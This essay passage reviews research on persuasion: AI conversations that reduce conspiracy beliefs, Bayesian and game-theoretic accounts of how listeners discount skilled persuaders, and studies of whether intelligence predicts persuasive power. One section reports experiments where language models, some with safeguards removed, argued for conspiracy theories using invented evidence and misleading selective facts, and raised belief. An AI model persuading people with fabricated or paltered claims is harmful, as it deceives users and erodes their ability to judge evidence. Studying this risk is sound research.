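The same approach has worked with less evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) held such conversations within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. A plain list of the known facts reduced belief much less. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more often said that it was too early to know or asked what would count as proof. Those can also be good reasons to doubt a conspiracy theory, since a lack of information isn't evidence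 of a plot.

The effects on beliefs about later events were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had been through the earlier debunking had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, debunking made no detectable difference to beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success with much older theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

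### Did the facts do the work?

A friendly, patient and fluent machine might persuade people for reasons that have nothing to do with its evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, therefore changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
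| The model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Without evidence or reasoning, the model's effect fell by about two-thirds, although it still told people their theory was false. It instead told more stories and talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

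The differences between the other versions are less certain. The experiment could reliably detect a difference from the standard version only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. So a friendly tone or the impression that the model is neutral could matter somewhat, but neither seems essential.

A second experiment, with 903 participants, replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the message had about 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, so most of the benefit came from the first answer rather than from wearing people down.

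Both versions answered the participant's own reasons, so they don't conflict with Argyle and colleagues' finding that personalised messages add little. A message that suits a 50-year-old Republican may still not address why that particular person believes the moon landing was fake. Knowing a listener's objection may help a persuader more than knowing the listener's personality.

The experiment shows that this model needed facts to achieve its full effect on these people. It may understate the power of storytelling, because language models may be better at summarising evidence than at moving people. A gifted preacher might have done far better than the 3.8 points the model achieved without facts. The result is still evidence against the claim that reasons count for little, because the model had such a large effect when it used facts.

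People can also become less sure of a belief without learning anything new. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that only asked believers about their reasons and doubts. Their belief weakened, as did that of people who wrote about their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. But reflection lowered belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as belief in conspiracy theories. It seems to make people less sure of whatever they reflect on, whether or not it is true. The most conspiracy-minded participants did not change. The study also included only people who were fairly but not completely sure of their belief, so most probably had some doubts already.

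### Does it matter who is speaking?

If it is mainly the facts that persuade people, the same words should be about as persuasive when people think they come from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All 955 were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. About a fifth of the people in the "expert" group suspected they were talking to a machine, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

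*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found something different when the conversation was about COVID-19. People who thought they were talking to a human lowered their belief by nearly 14 points relative to a control group, compared with 8 points for people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. They also thought their partner was more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the human label look more effective if those people also doubted the arguments. However, the two groups started with similar beliefs.

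Ballot and colleagues think the topic may explain the disagreement, since people may trust a machine less about their own health. They also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

Listeners therefore judge the speaker as well as the argument. But the conversations lowered belief under both labels, so the arguments could work without listeners thinking the speaker was a machine.

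### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

These conversations were all meant to move people towards the truth, so they can't show whether the evidence persuaded people because it was true or because it looked like evidence. Finding out required someone to argue for the conspiracy as well.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans in three experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Their average rating of the theory beforehand was near the middle of the scale. One of three versions of GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory. In the first two experiments, it was allowed to lie.

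| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, but ratings barely changed in the control groups of the earlier studies. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories people named as false, so the model was mostly raising belief in falsehoods.

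In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, at 4.1 compared with 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also said they had learned more from the arguments for it. The reasoning seemed strong without being good. In one conversation, the standard model used invented evidence to convince someone that the government was controlling people's behaviour with aircraft vapour trails, and the person's confidence rose from 49 to 99. Nobody in such a conversation can stop to check a dozen claims, so an invented study looks much like a real one.

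Limiting the model to accurate claims cut its success at promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds, but hardly changed its success at debunking them. Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations, so the overall average implies that belief rose by about 8 points when the model did argue for the theory.

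Eight points is a lot for an advocate who has to defend mostly false theories with mostly true claims. The model persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which philosophers and psychologists call *paltering*. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately might find nothing wrong. The photograph of the rippling flag also misleads because the context is missing.

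A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models, which again had permission to invent evidence. Three raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the conspiracies and argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Lying more did not obviously help the other three. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 points, and 89 per cent of its claims for the conspiracies were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41 per cent of its claims false.

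The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People also seem more careful about what they say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory greatly reduced the share who would post in support of it, while arguments for it increased that share only a little, if at all.

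These participants began undecided, so the results don't show that a model could convert a firm sceptic. The corrections also came immediately, from the same source that had just admitted to misleading participants. Outside an experiment, a person who has heard a convincing lie may never hear a correction.

### Back to steps (3) and (5)

Step (3) is right that many intelligent people believe conspiracy theories, and most believers in the debunking experiments went on believing them. In *Just the Facts*, average belief after the standard conversation was still about 70 out of 100 in the first experiment. But the sceptical argument also works only if good arguments can't move believers, and a few minutes of relevant evidence moved many of them.

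None of these experiments measured the believers' intelligence. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade in the experiments that tested arguments on both sides, which fits the older finding that intelligent listeners are somewhat more resistant. People who described themselves as open to evidence changed their views more than others, but they were asked about their openness after the conversation, which may have influenced their answers.

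Some believers have probably never heard the other side, but in *Just the Facts*, people who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory shifted their beliefs about as much as people who hadn't. Those who had found the earlier arguments weak shifted less. Perhaps believers' friends had called the theory ridiculous without answering their reasons for believing it. Few people know enough about subjects as different as steel and Kennedy's autopsy to answer every believer they meet.

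Step (5) is false if it means that reasons have little influence. Evidence produced most of the model's effect on committed believers, and people changed their minds about theories that appealed to them. In the argument, appeal means what draws people to an idea *apart from* the evidence for it, so looking well supported doesn't count as appeal. Someone who believes a theory because of an invented study is responding to what they take to be evidence.

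The persuader therefore needs a case that looks strong to the listener. Usually the case must really be strong if the listener can check it, as with the puzzle about Linda, but a false case may persuade him just as well if he can't.

Experts may also be less handicapped than it seemed earlier by having to stay close to the evidence while conspiracy theorists can say anything. In these experiments, the debunking model was almost as persuasive when it kept to accurate claims, because it had enough good arguments that were true. Being free to lie helped the conspiracy side a great deal, mainly because it had fewer such arguments.

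## Why listeners discount a clever persuader

Listeners may know how skilled a persuader is and discount his arguments accordingly, as a buyer does when he notices that a salesman is charming. Extra skill might then gain the persuader nothing, or even count against him, contrary to the assumption in step (1) that the side that is better at arguing will win more people over.

### Refusing to be argued into things

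When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was young, he read pseudohistory. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls that Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, until he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He finally broke this cycle by reading other cranks. One theory traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the earth's orbit. Every author was convincing, but they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was no judge of arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

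*Epistemic learned helplessness* is his name for the habit of no longer acting on arguments after too many of them have turned out to be wrong. If he hears a good argument that historians have misunderstood the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people should respond to arguments this way nearly all the time, because otherwise any persuasive politician, swindler or lover could talk them into anything.

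This habit could explain why some of the intelligent people in step (3) aren't persuaded. They follow the expert's explanation and find nothing wrong with it, but plausible explanations have misled them before. The habit protects whatever they already believe, true or false. Alexander points out that in some circles the weird claim is that astrology doesn't work. He also admits that only people without the habit can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

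### How listeners check what they hear

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, for judging whether to believe a speaker and a message. They reason that people depend on what others tell them, but that speakers and listeners rarely have exactly the same interests. If nobody checked anything, liars would do so well that listening would stop being worthwhile.

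People can be vigilant without being constantly suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we casually watch where they are going and pay more attention when someone is staggering.

Listeners check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false. Listeners also check the message against what they already believe. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is only 22, you have to doubt either her claim or your belief, because hardly anyone qualifies that young.

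A speaker can use the second kind of check to persuade a listener who doesn't fully trust her. In another of the paper's examples, Andy thinks Steve has no girlfriend. Barbara disagrees, but expects Andy won't take her word for it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and can conclude that Steve has a girlfriend without relying on Barbara's opinion. Sperber and his co-author Hugo Mercier think people reason mainly to convince listeners who won't simply trust them and to judge the arguments of others.

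In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance" because he thinks vigilance made our ancestors more receptive to what others told them. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. If our ancestors were like them, they started out stubborn, and better checks allowed them to accept more. Mercier therefore rejects the idea that vigilance evolved in an arms race between liars and gullible listeners.

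He also gives an example of communication between enemies. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows the dogs that they are fit enough to get away. The dogs can rely on the signal because a lame gazelle can't jump like that. Similarly, an argument should convince a careful listener because someone defending a falsehood would have had trouble producing it.

### The arithmetic of the discount

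Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true. An ordinary advocate argues for it. He can produce a convincing case 80 per cent of the time if such a claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 300 are true and 700 false, so he makes a convincing case for 240 true claims and 140 false ones. After hearing a convincing case, the listener's belief should be

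240 ÷ (240 + 140) = 63 per cent.

A brilliant advocate can produce a convincing case 99 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false. That makes 297 true claims and 630 false ones, so the listener's belief should be

297 ÷ (297 + 630) = 32 per cent.

The brilliant advocate's case barely moves her from 30 per cent, because she would have expected to hear a convincing case whether or not the claim was true. How far a case moves her depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 4 (80 ÷ 20) for the ordinary advocate and only 1.1 for the brilliant one.

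| | Ordinary advocate | Brilliant advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a convincing case | 4 | 1.1 |
| Belief after a convincing case | 63% | 32% |
| Belief after an unconvincing case | 10% | 4% |

An unconvincing case lowers a listener's belief in a claim, and lowers it more when the advocate is brilliant, because even he couldn't make the claim look good. If she expects to hear the best evidence available and gets something weak, she learns that there is probably nothing better. Gwern's *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* uses this kind of reasoning to explain how an argument against someone's view could rationally strengthen that view.

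If the listener acts on a claim only when she thinks it more likely true than false, the ordinary advocate persuades her to act in 38 cases out of 100 and the brilliant one never does. This is the "rise, then fall" curve, in which more skill eventually means less success. Honest advocates are hurt too, because even when the claim is true, the listener's belief in it averages 52 per cent after hearing the ordinary advocate and 32 per cent after hearing the brilliant one. An expert known for being able to argue anything may therefore do worse than a less clever colleague with the same evidence.

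Alexander's trouble with Velikovsky also fits. If two equally brilliant advocates argue opposite sides convincingly, the listener should stay at 30 per cent, where she began.

All these results depend on the invented figure of 90 per cent for false claims. Alexander's complete refusal to change his mind would be right only if false claims were as easy to argue for as true ones. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in *The Bottom Line*, where he argues that the conclusion a hired arguer writes down is evidence only of who paid him more. dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case, so a convincing case is usually some evidence. This seems right for most everyday claims, since there are many things that no barrister could get a jury to believe.

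Intelligence may also help people argue for true claims more than for false ones. An able scientist who checks her work and drops ideas that fail might make a convincing case 99 per cent of the time when a claim is true and 5 per cent when it is false. A convincing case from her should then raise a listener's belief in the claim from 30 to 89 per cent. Listeners therefore have reason to discount skill at making anything sound true, but not skill at finding out what is true, though the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

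### When the listener doesn't know

But if the listener mistakes the brilliant advocate for an ordinary one, a convincing case raises her belief to 63 per cent, and he makes one nine times in ten even when the claim is false. Across false claims, her belief rises on average from 30 to 58 per cent. A truly ordinary advocate would have lowered it to 20 per cent, because he would usually have failed to make a convincing case.

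Persuaders therefore gain a lot by hiding their skill, and they often do. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony turns Rome against the conspirators with a speech in which he tells the crowd that he is no orator, just a plain, blunt man.

This also bears on step (6). If people knew that a machine could make an excellent case for anything, they would have good reason to ignore any of its arguments they couldn't check. But the same machine might be very persuasive on a website where everyone thought it was a retired teacher.

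### True statements, carefully chosen

A persuader can mislead without lying by choosing which facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is equally likely to have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

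The answer depends on how he chose those flips. If he picked them before anyone tossed the coin, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89 per cent. If he wanted to make the coin look biased towards heads and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, the probability is 59 per cent. If he named every head he saw, the other seven flips were tails, so the probability is 6 per cent. The listener needs to know what he would have said if the coin had landed differently.

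Economists have studied this sort of problem since around 1980. Frechette (2017) sorts their main models by whether the listener can verify the speaker's messages and whether the speaker commits to a way of reporting before learning the facts.

### Cheap talk

In the first model, the listener can't verify anything and the speaker hasn't committed in advance to how he will report what he knows. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker will give only a rough indication of what he knows, though it can be more precise when his interests are closer to the listener's.

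Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs on a scale from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely, and the owner doesn't. The mechanic always wants her to pay for 10 units more than the car needs. If she believed exact figures, he would add 10 to each, so she can't believe them. But she can believe him if he says only that the job is "small" (under 30) or "large" (over 30). She will then pay for 15 or 65 units, the middle of each range. If the car needs exactly 30, he would like her to pay for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no preference between the two words. Below 30 he prefers "small", and above 30 he prefers "large", so he has no reason to lie.

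If the mechanic wanted only 2 units too many, he could use as many as five categories, but if he wanted 25 too many, nothing he said would tell the owner anything. Being more intelligent or eloquent wouldn't change these limits, as long as his financial interest stayed the same and the owner understood what he stood to gain.

### Disclosure

In a *disclosure* model, the speaker can keep quiet about his evidence but can't fake it. Imagine that an inspector grades restaurants from 1 to 5, and each owner decides whether to display the certificate. The owners with a 5 display it. Diners then assume that a restaurant without a certificate got 4 at best, so the owners with a 4 display theirs to avoid being lumped in with worse places. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and the 2s, until diners can assume that anyone who displays nothing got a 1. The economists Milgrom and Grossman described this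 *unravelling* in 1981. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on games with evidence, explains that it happens because the best type of speaker always gains by proving what he is.

Unravelling can fail when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker has any evidence, since an owner without a certificate may still be waiting for the inspector. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a listener who believes the speaker has more evidence will respond less favourably to every message he could send. Speakers therefore always prefer listeners to think they have less. The proof covers many kinds of evidence, but it assumes that the players are fully rational and that the game reaches the outcome that is best for the listener.

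Suppose a juror thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and the prosecutor offers no DNA evidence. The prosecutor would have kept quiet about a DNA test that cleared the defendant. If the juror thinks prosecutors have a DNA result in 20 per cent of cases, she should lower her belief in guilt only to 44 per cent, but if she thinks they have one in 90 per cent of cases, she should lower it to 9 per cent. Rappoport cites research on this "CSI effect", in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

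A very intelligent persuader has probably found more evidence than a dull one, so listeners should be more suspicious of what he leaves out. Experts may face the same suspicion. If someone believes that the government has a complete record of an event, every gap in the official account will look like concealment, even when nobody knows the answer.

### Bayesian persuasion

In the third model, the speaker decides how to gather the evidence and must then report whatever he finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she would acquit every defendant, and with a perfect one she would convict the 30 per cent who are guilty.

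The prosecutor can do better by choosing a test that also incriminates some innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so an incriminating result raises her belief in guilt to exactly 50 per cent, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

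The prosecutor has not changed the judge's average belief. She thinks the 60 defendants are 50 per cent likely to be guilty and is certain that the other 40 are innocent, which still averages 30 per cent. No test could change that, because a rational listener's beliefs, averaged over the possible results, must equal the belief she started with. The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. It doesn't matter to him whether she thinks an acquitted man is 30 per cent likely to be guilty or certainly innocent, so he can let her become certain that some defendants are innocent in return for making her suspect the others enough to convict them.

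Skill at designing tests therefore helps a prosecutor even against a rational listener who understands what the prosecutor is doing, but only up to a point. Each conviction requires the listener to believe there is at least a 50 per cent chance of guilt, and the listener's average belief across all cases must stay at 30 per cent, so even a far cleverer prosecutor could never win more than 60 per cent of cases.

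The brilliant advocate in the earlier example could learn from this prosecutor. He never gets his way because he argues too well for false claims. If he could commit to making a convincing case for only 42 per cent of those claims, he would win about 59 times in 100. Lobbyists face a similar choice when they fund research, since a study certain to support them would persuade nobody.

The rule about averages holds only if the listener's starting belief is accurate, so it doesn't prove that nobody can ever persuade a rational person. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a theory that is nearly always false will tend to move towards the truth when he hears honest evidence. Kamenica (2019) also notes that the theory of persuasion is about people who understand how the information came about, and few real listeners know how an advocate chose his evidence.

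### When a clever persuader escapes the discount

A listener has little reason to discount a persuader who wants the same outcome she does. A climber who asks her partner whether the rope is sound can believe his answer, because his life depends on the rope too. In the laboratory disclosure games of *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that senders whose interests matched the receiver's told the receiver everything, while the others sent vague messages.

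Checking also helps listeners. If anyone can see whether an answer is right, as with a demonstrable puzzle, a persuader can't make a convincing case for a wrong one, so the likelihood ratio stays high however clever he is. Partial checking can help too. In an experiment in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), senders made a two-part claim of which at most one part could be verified, and this evidence still helped the receivers.

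A speaker's good record can replace checking her arguments. Suppose a forecaster has made twenty surprising predictions and eighteen have come true. A listener doesn't need to understand her arguments, or guess how well she could have argued for a falsehood, because the record shows how often she is right when she sounds convincing. But a record may not carry over to a new subject, and a swindler may give honest advice for years before the one time he lies.

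Experts often have the last two advantages when they deal with each other. One virologist can check another's data and knows whose results have held up, but the public usually sees neither the data nor the track record.

### Do real listeners discount in the right places?

The models assume that listeners know how able the persuader is and what he wants, and that they calculate correctly. Real people might discount a clever persuader's claims far too little. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each one on reading it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In a later experiment with statements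 that would matter if they were false, such as that Patrick is a good father, this effect disappeared.

People who do care may still discount selectively. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had participants play disclosure games in which they should have assumed the worst about anything the sender left vague. Participants were less sceptical than usual when the worst would have hurt their self-image, but no more sceptical than usual when scepticism would have flattered them. A persuader can therefore escape some of the discount by telling people what they want to hear about themselves.

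The conversations about conspiracy theories also give little sign of a large discount, since warning participants that the model would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Perhaps they ignored the warning or found the facts convincing despite it.

Listeners are also poor judges of whom to discount. Sperber and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had no time limit, so people seem to form an impression almost at once. Research on lie detection shows that even trained people struggle to spot a liar from his behaviour. Listeners may therefore discount a persuader with an honest face less than they should.

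The checks probably work worst on ideas that have passed through many people. If ten friends repeat a claim they all got from the same broadcaster, their agreement can feel like ten separate reasons to believe it. Sperber and colleagues accept that vigilance doesn't stop false ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through whole populations. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers who don't welcome dissenters and distrust even a neutral observer, and suggests that such people have given up vigilance towards their own side.

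Mercier thinks people more often reject too much than believe too much. He says that people who believe falsehoods about vaccines or elections have all heard the correct version and rejected it. They may have heard the conclusion, but many have never heard the reasons for it. He also says that people are better at changing their minds in conversation with friends and colleagues, where they can ask questions, than when strangers bombard them with claims.

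Yudkowsky warns against the related mistake of dismissing an unwelcome argument on the grounds that a clever person selected the evidence. Anyone can do this, but a listener who already knows the subject has less excuse, because he can weigh the facts himself.

People seem to discount for a persuader's skill only some of the time, and often in the wrong cases. The theory therefore shows that more skill need not persuade more, but not how often this happens. A listener who assumes every expert is a brilliant advocate will give an honest, ordinary expert's claim a 32 per cent chance of being true when she should give it 63 per cent, and he can do little to change this by arguing better.

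## Whether more intelligent people persuade better

Step (4) is the claim that persuasive power does not rise reliably with intelligence. To test this directly, researchers would have to give several hundred people an intelligence test, ask each to persuade a random sample of listeners, and compare those listeners with a control group. The best-known studies of ordinary persuaders follow much of this design but don't include an intelligence test.

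### Who writes persuasive arguments

In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023) asked 597 American Democrats and Republicans to write a persuasive argument on any political topic. Some addressed their own party, some the other party and some the average American. The most successful quarter of writers earned double pay. Another 3,131 Americans then each rated six arguments on how strong, valid and satisfying they were. These raters knew which party each writer supported but nothing else about the writer.

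The intended audience made the biggest difference. Arguments written for the other party scored 0.38 standard deviations lower than those written for the average American, and arguments written for the writer's own party scored 0.21 higher. The writers' traits mattered much less. Women's arguments scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher than men's. Liberals did slightly better than conservatives. People with weak ties to their party and people who readily admit they might be wrong also did slightly better than others. Lees says in Dolan (2023), *Women, liberals, and the intellectually humble*, that women's arguments did better partly because they were longer and used fewer words expressing dominance.

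The researchers didn't test the writers' intelligence and used education only as a control. The closest thing to a cognitive measure is the school-grade level of the writing. Arguments written at a higher level tended to get better ratings, which may mean that verbal ability helps, or that people who put more effort into their arguments also wrote in a more complicated way.

The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Each person wrote only one argument, so the study can't distinguish persuasive people from people who happened to write one good paragraph.

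A newer study, Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?*, did measure changes of opinion. Martin Naunov and two colleagues asked more than 400 people to write arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights for someone who disagreed with them. More than 3,000 others gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, read randomly chosen arguments against their views, then answered again. A control group of 500 answered twice without reading anything.

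About 30 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and about 11 per cent moved the reader away from the argument, no more than measurement error would produce. Error should shift about as many answers towards the argument as away from it, so perhaps one attempt in five really changed someone's opinion. The university doesn't report how much those opinions changed.

The successful writers could see the issue from the reader's side, told personal stories, and pointed out common ground. Writers did worst when they stressed how much they knew about politics and how involved they were in it. Bombarding readers with facts didn't work either.

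This seems to conflict with the conversations about conspiracy theories, where most of the persuasion came from facts. But in those conversations, the model knew why the person believed the theory and chose facts that addressed those reasons. Naunov's writers were addressing strangers whose reasons they could only guess, and a fact that doesn't address a reader's reasons may only annoy him. Opinions on immigration also depend on values, which facts alone can't settle.

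Seeing another person's side is partly a mental skill, so intelligence might help with it. It doesn't seem to depend on resembling the listener. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* (2024) reports eight experiments in which persuaders did not reliably do better with people from similar backgrounds.

### Knowledge and influence in conversation

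A quick mind might help a persuader most when responding to the other person, which written messages don't allow. Combs (2026), in *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations*, reanalysed two experiments in which pairs of strangers chatted through an app. In one, a Democrat and a Republican each tried to convince the other about immigration or gun control. In the other, two Democrats tried to agree on which candidate had the best chance of beating Donald Trump in 2020. Combs measured each person's influence by how far their partner's opinion moved towards theirs.

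In both experiments, people who knew more about politics were no more influential than people who knew less. This was true on two measures of opinion in each experiment, with between 389 and 816 people per measure. A correlation of 0.05 could easily go undetected in samples of that size, but a correlation of 0.3 would have been obvious.

Political knowledge usually correlates with intelligence, though the two are different. If intelligence had a large effect on influence in these chats, knowledge would probably have appeared to have some effect too. So the result is modest evidence for step (4), at least for short conversations between strangers.

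Combs also found that people could barely tell whether they had influenced their partner. Those who knew more about politics thought they had less influence, although they had just as much. This partly supports the sceptics who say that persuaders get too little feedback to become highly skilled.

### Leaders, salespeople and manipulators

Researchers have tested the intelligence of people in jobs that require persuasion, but the outcomes they measure include a lot besides persuasion.

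*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. "Leadership" covers both who becomes a leader and how well leaders do. A leader can be effective because she makes good decisions, whether or not she is persuasive. According to the Mendoza School of Business at Notre Dame, Judge and colleagues suggest that leaders need intelligence to make effective decisions and dominance to convince others. That would make the correlation largely irrelevant to persuasion.

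Leadership was also more closely associated with how intelligent people seemed than with their test scores. People may follow those who seem clever, or they may assume that anyone in charge is clever. *Great man or great myth*, a later quantitative review, found that the link between personal traits and effective leadership depends on how senior the leader is and how researchers measure the traits and the results. A single correlation is therefore unlikely to hold for all leaders.

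Sales figures look like a better measure of persuasion. In a 1998 meta-analysis by Andrew Vinchur and colleagues, general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but at only 0.04 with how much they sold. Supervisors may have rated intelligent salespeople highly for understanding the product and writing good reports, even if they sold no more than others.

Sales figures depend partly on luck, such as whether someone gets a rich territory, and luck weakens every correlation. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because the drive to achieve correlated at 0.41 with sales. Ambitious salespeople may simply call on more customers without being more persuasive.

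However, in a newer meta-analysis from 2011, Willem Verbeke and colleagues listed cognitive aptitude among the five best predictors of sales performance, though they combined several measures of performance. They suggested that salespeople have increasingly become "knowledge brokers", who have to understand a customer's problem before they can sell a solution. An earlier study by Verbeke and others found that intelligent salespeople performed best of all if they were socially skilled and worst of all if they were not. If this holds generally, an average correlation near zero could hide a large benefit for some people and a large disadvantage for others.

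Two meta-analyses have found almost no link between intelligence and manipulative personality traits. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples in 2013 and found that intelligence was hardly related to Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use people), narcissism or psychopathy. Moritz Michels also found links close to zero in 2022. O'Boyle and colleagues found little support for the "evil genius" hypothesis, which is that manipulative people are unusually intelligent because manipulation most benefits people who are clever enough to get away with it. They also found little support for the rival hypothesis that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate.

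But the questionnaires in these studies measure how willing people are to manipulate others, which is weak evidence of how well they do it. A skilled swindler and a clumsy one might give the same answers. The result suggests that intelligence doesn't make people want to manipulate others, but it leaves open whether intelligent manipulators are more successful.

### Sounding competent

Confident speakers can have a lot of influence without being especially able. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff tested this in 2009 by having small groups of students solve mathematics problems from a business school admission test. Students with dominant personalities spoke up more, and the rest of their group rated them as better at mathematics, although they weren't. For 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody suggested.

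This is surprising because it is usually easy to show whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Many of the first answers may have been correct, so the 94 per cent doesn't mean that groups usually followed someone who was confident but wrong. But the ratings show that people misjudged who was good at mathematics even when they could have checked. When a group stops at the first plausible answer, its most able member has no chance to persuade the others.

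Dominance seems to help people persuade in person but not in writing, where Lees and colleagues found that dominant wording made arguments less persuasive. Readers can't see who spoke first or hear how confident the writer sounds.

Thinking quickly may also make people seem able. In 2016, William von Hippel and colleagues timed people as they answered easy general-knowledge questions and asked their friends how charismatic they were. Faster people were rated as more charismatic, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence and personality. This kind of speed overlaps with intelligence, so it is one way intelligence might help a persuader in conversation. But friends' ratings of charisma don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

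### Can a leader be too intelligent?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1985 that influence over a group should rise with a leader's intelligence up to a point and then fall. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain his theory as four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

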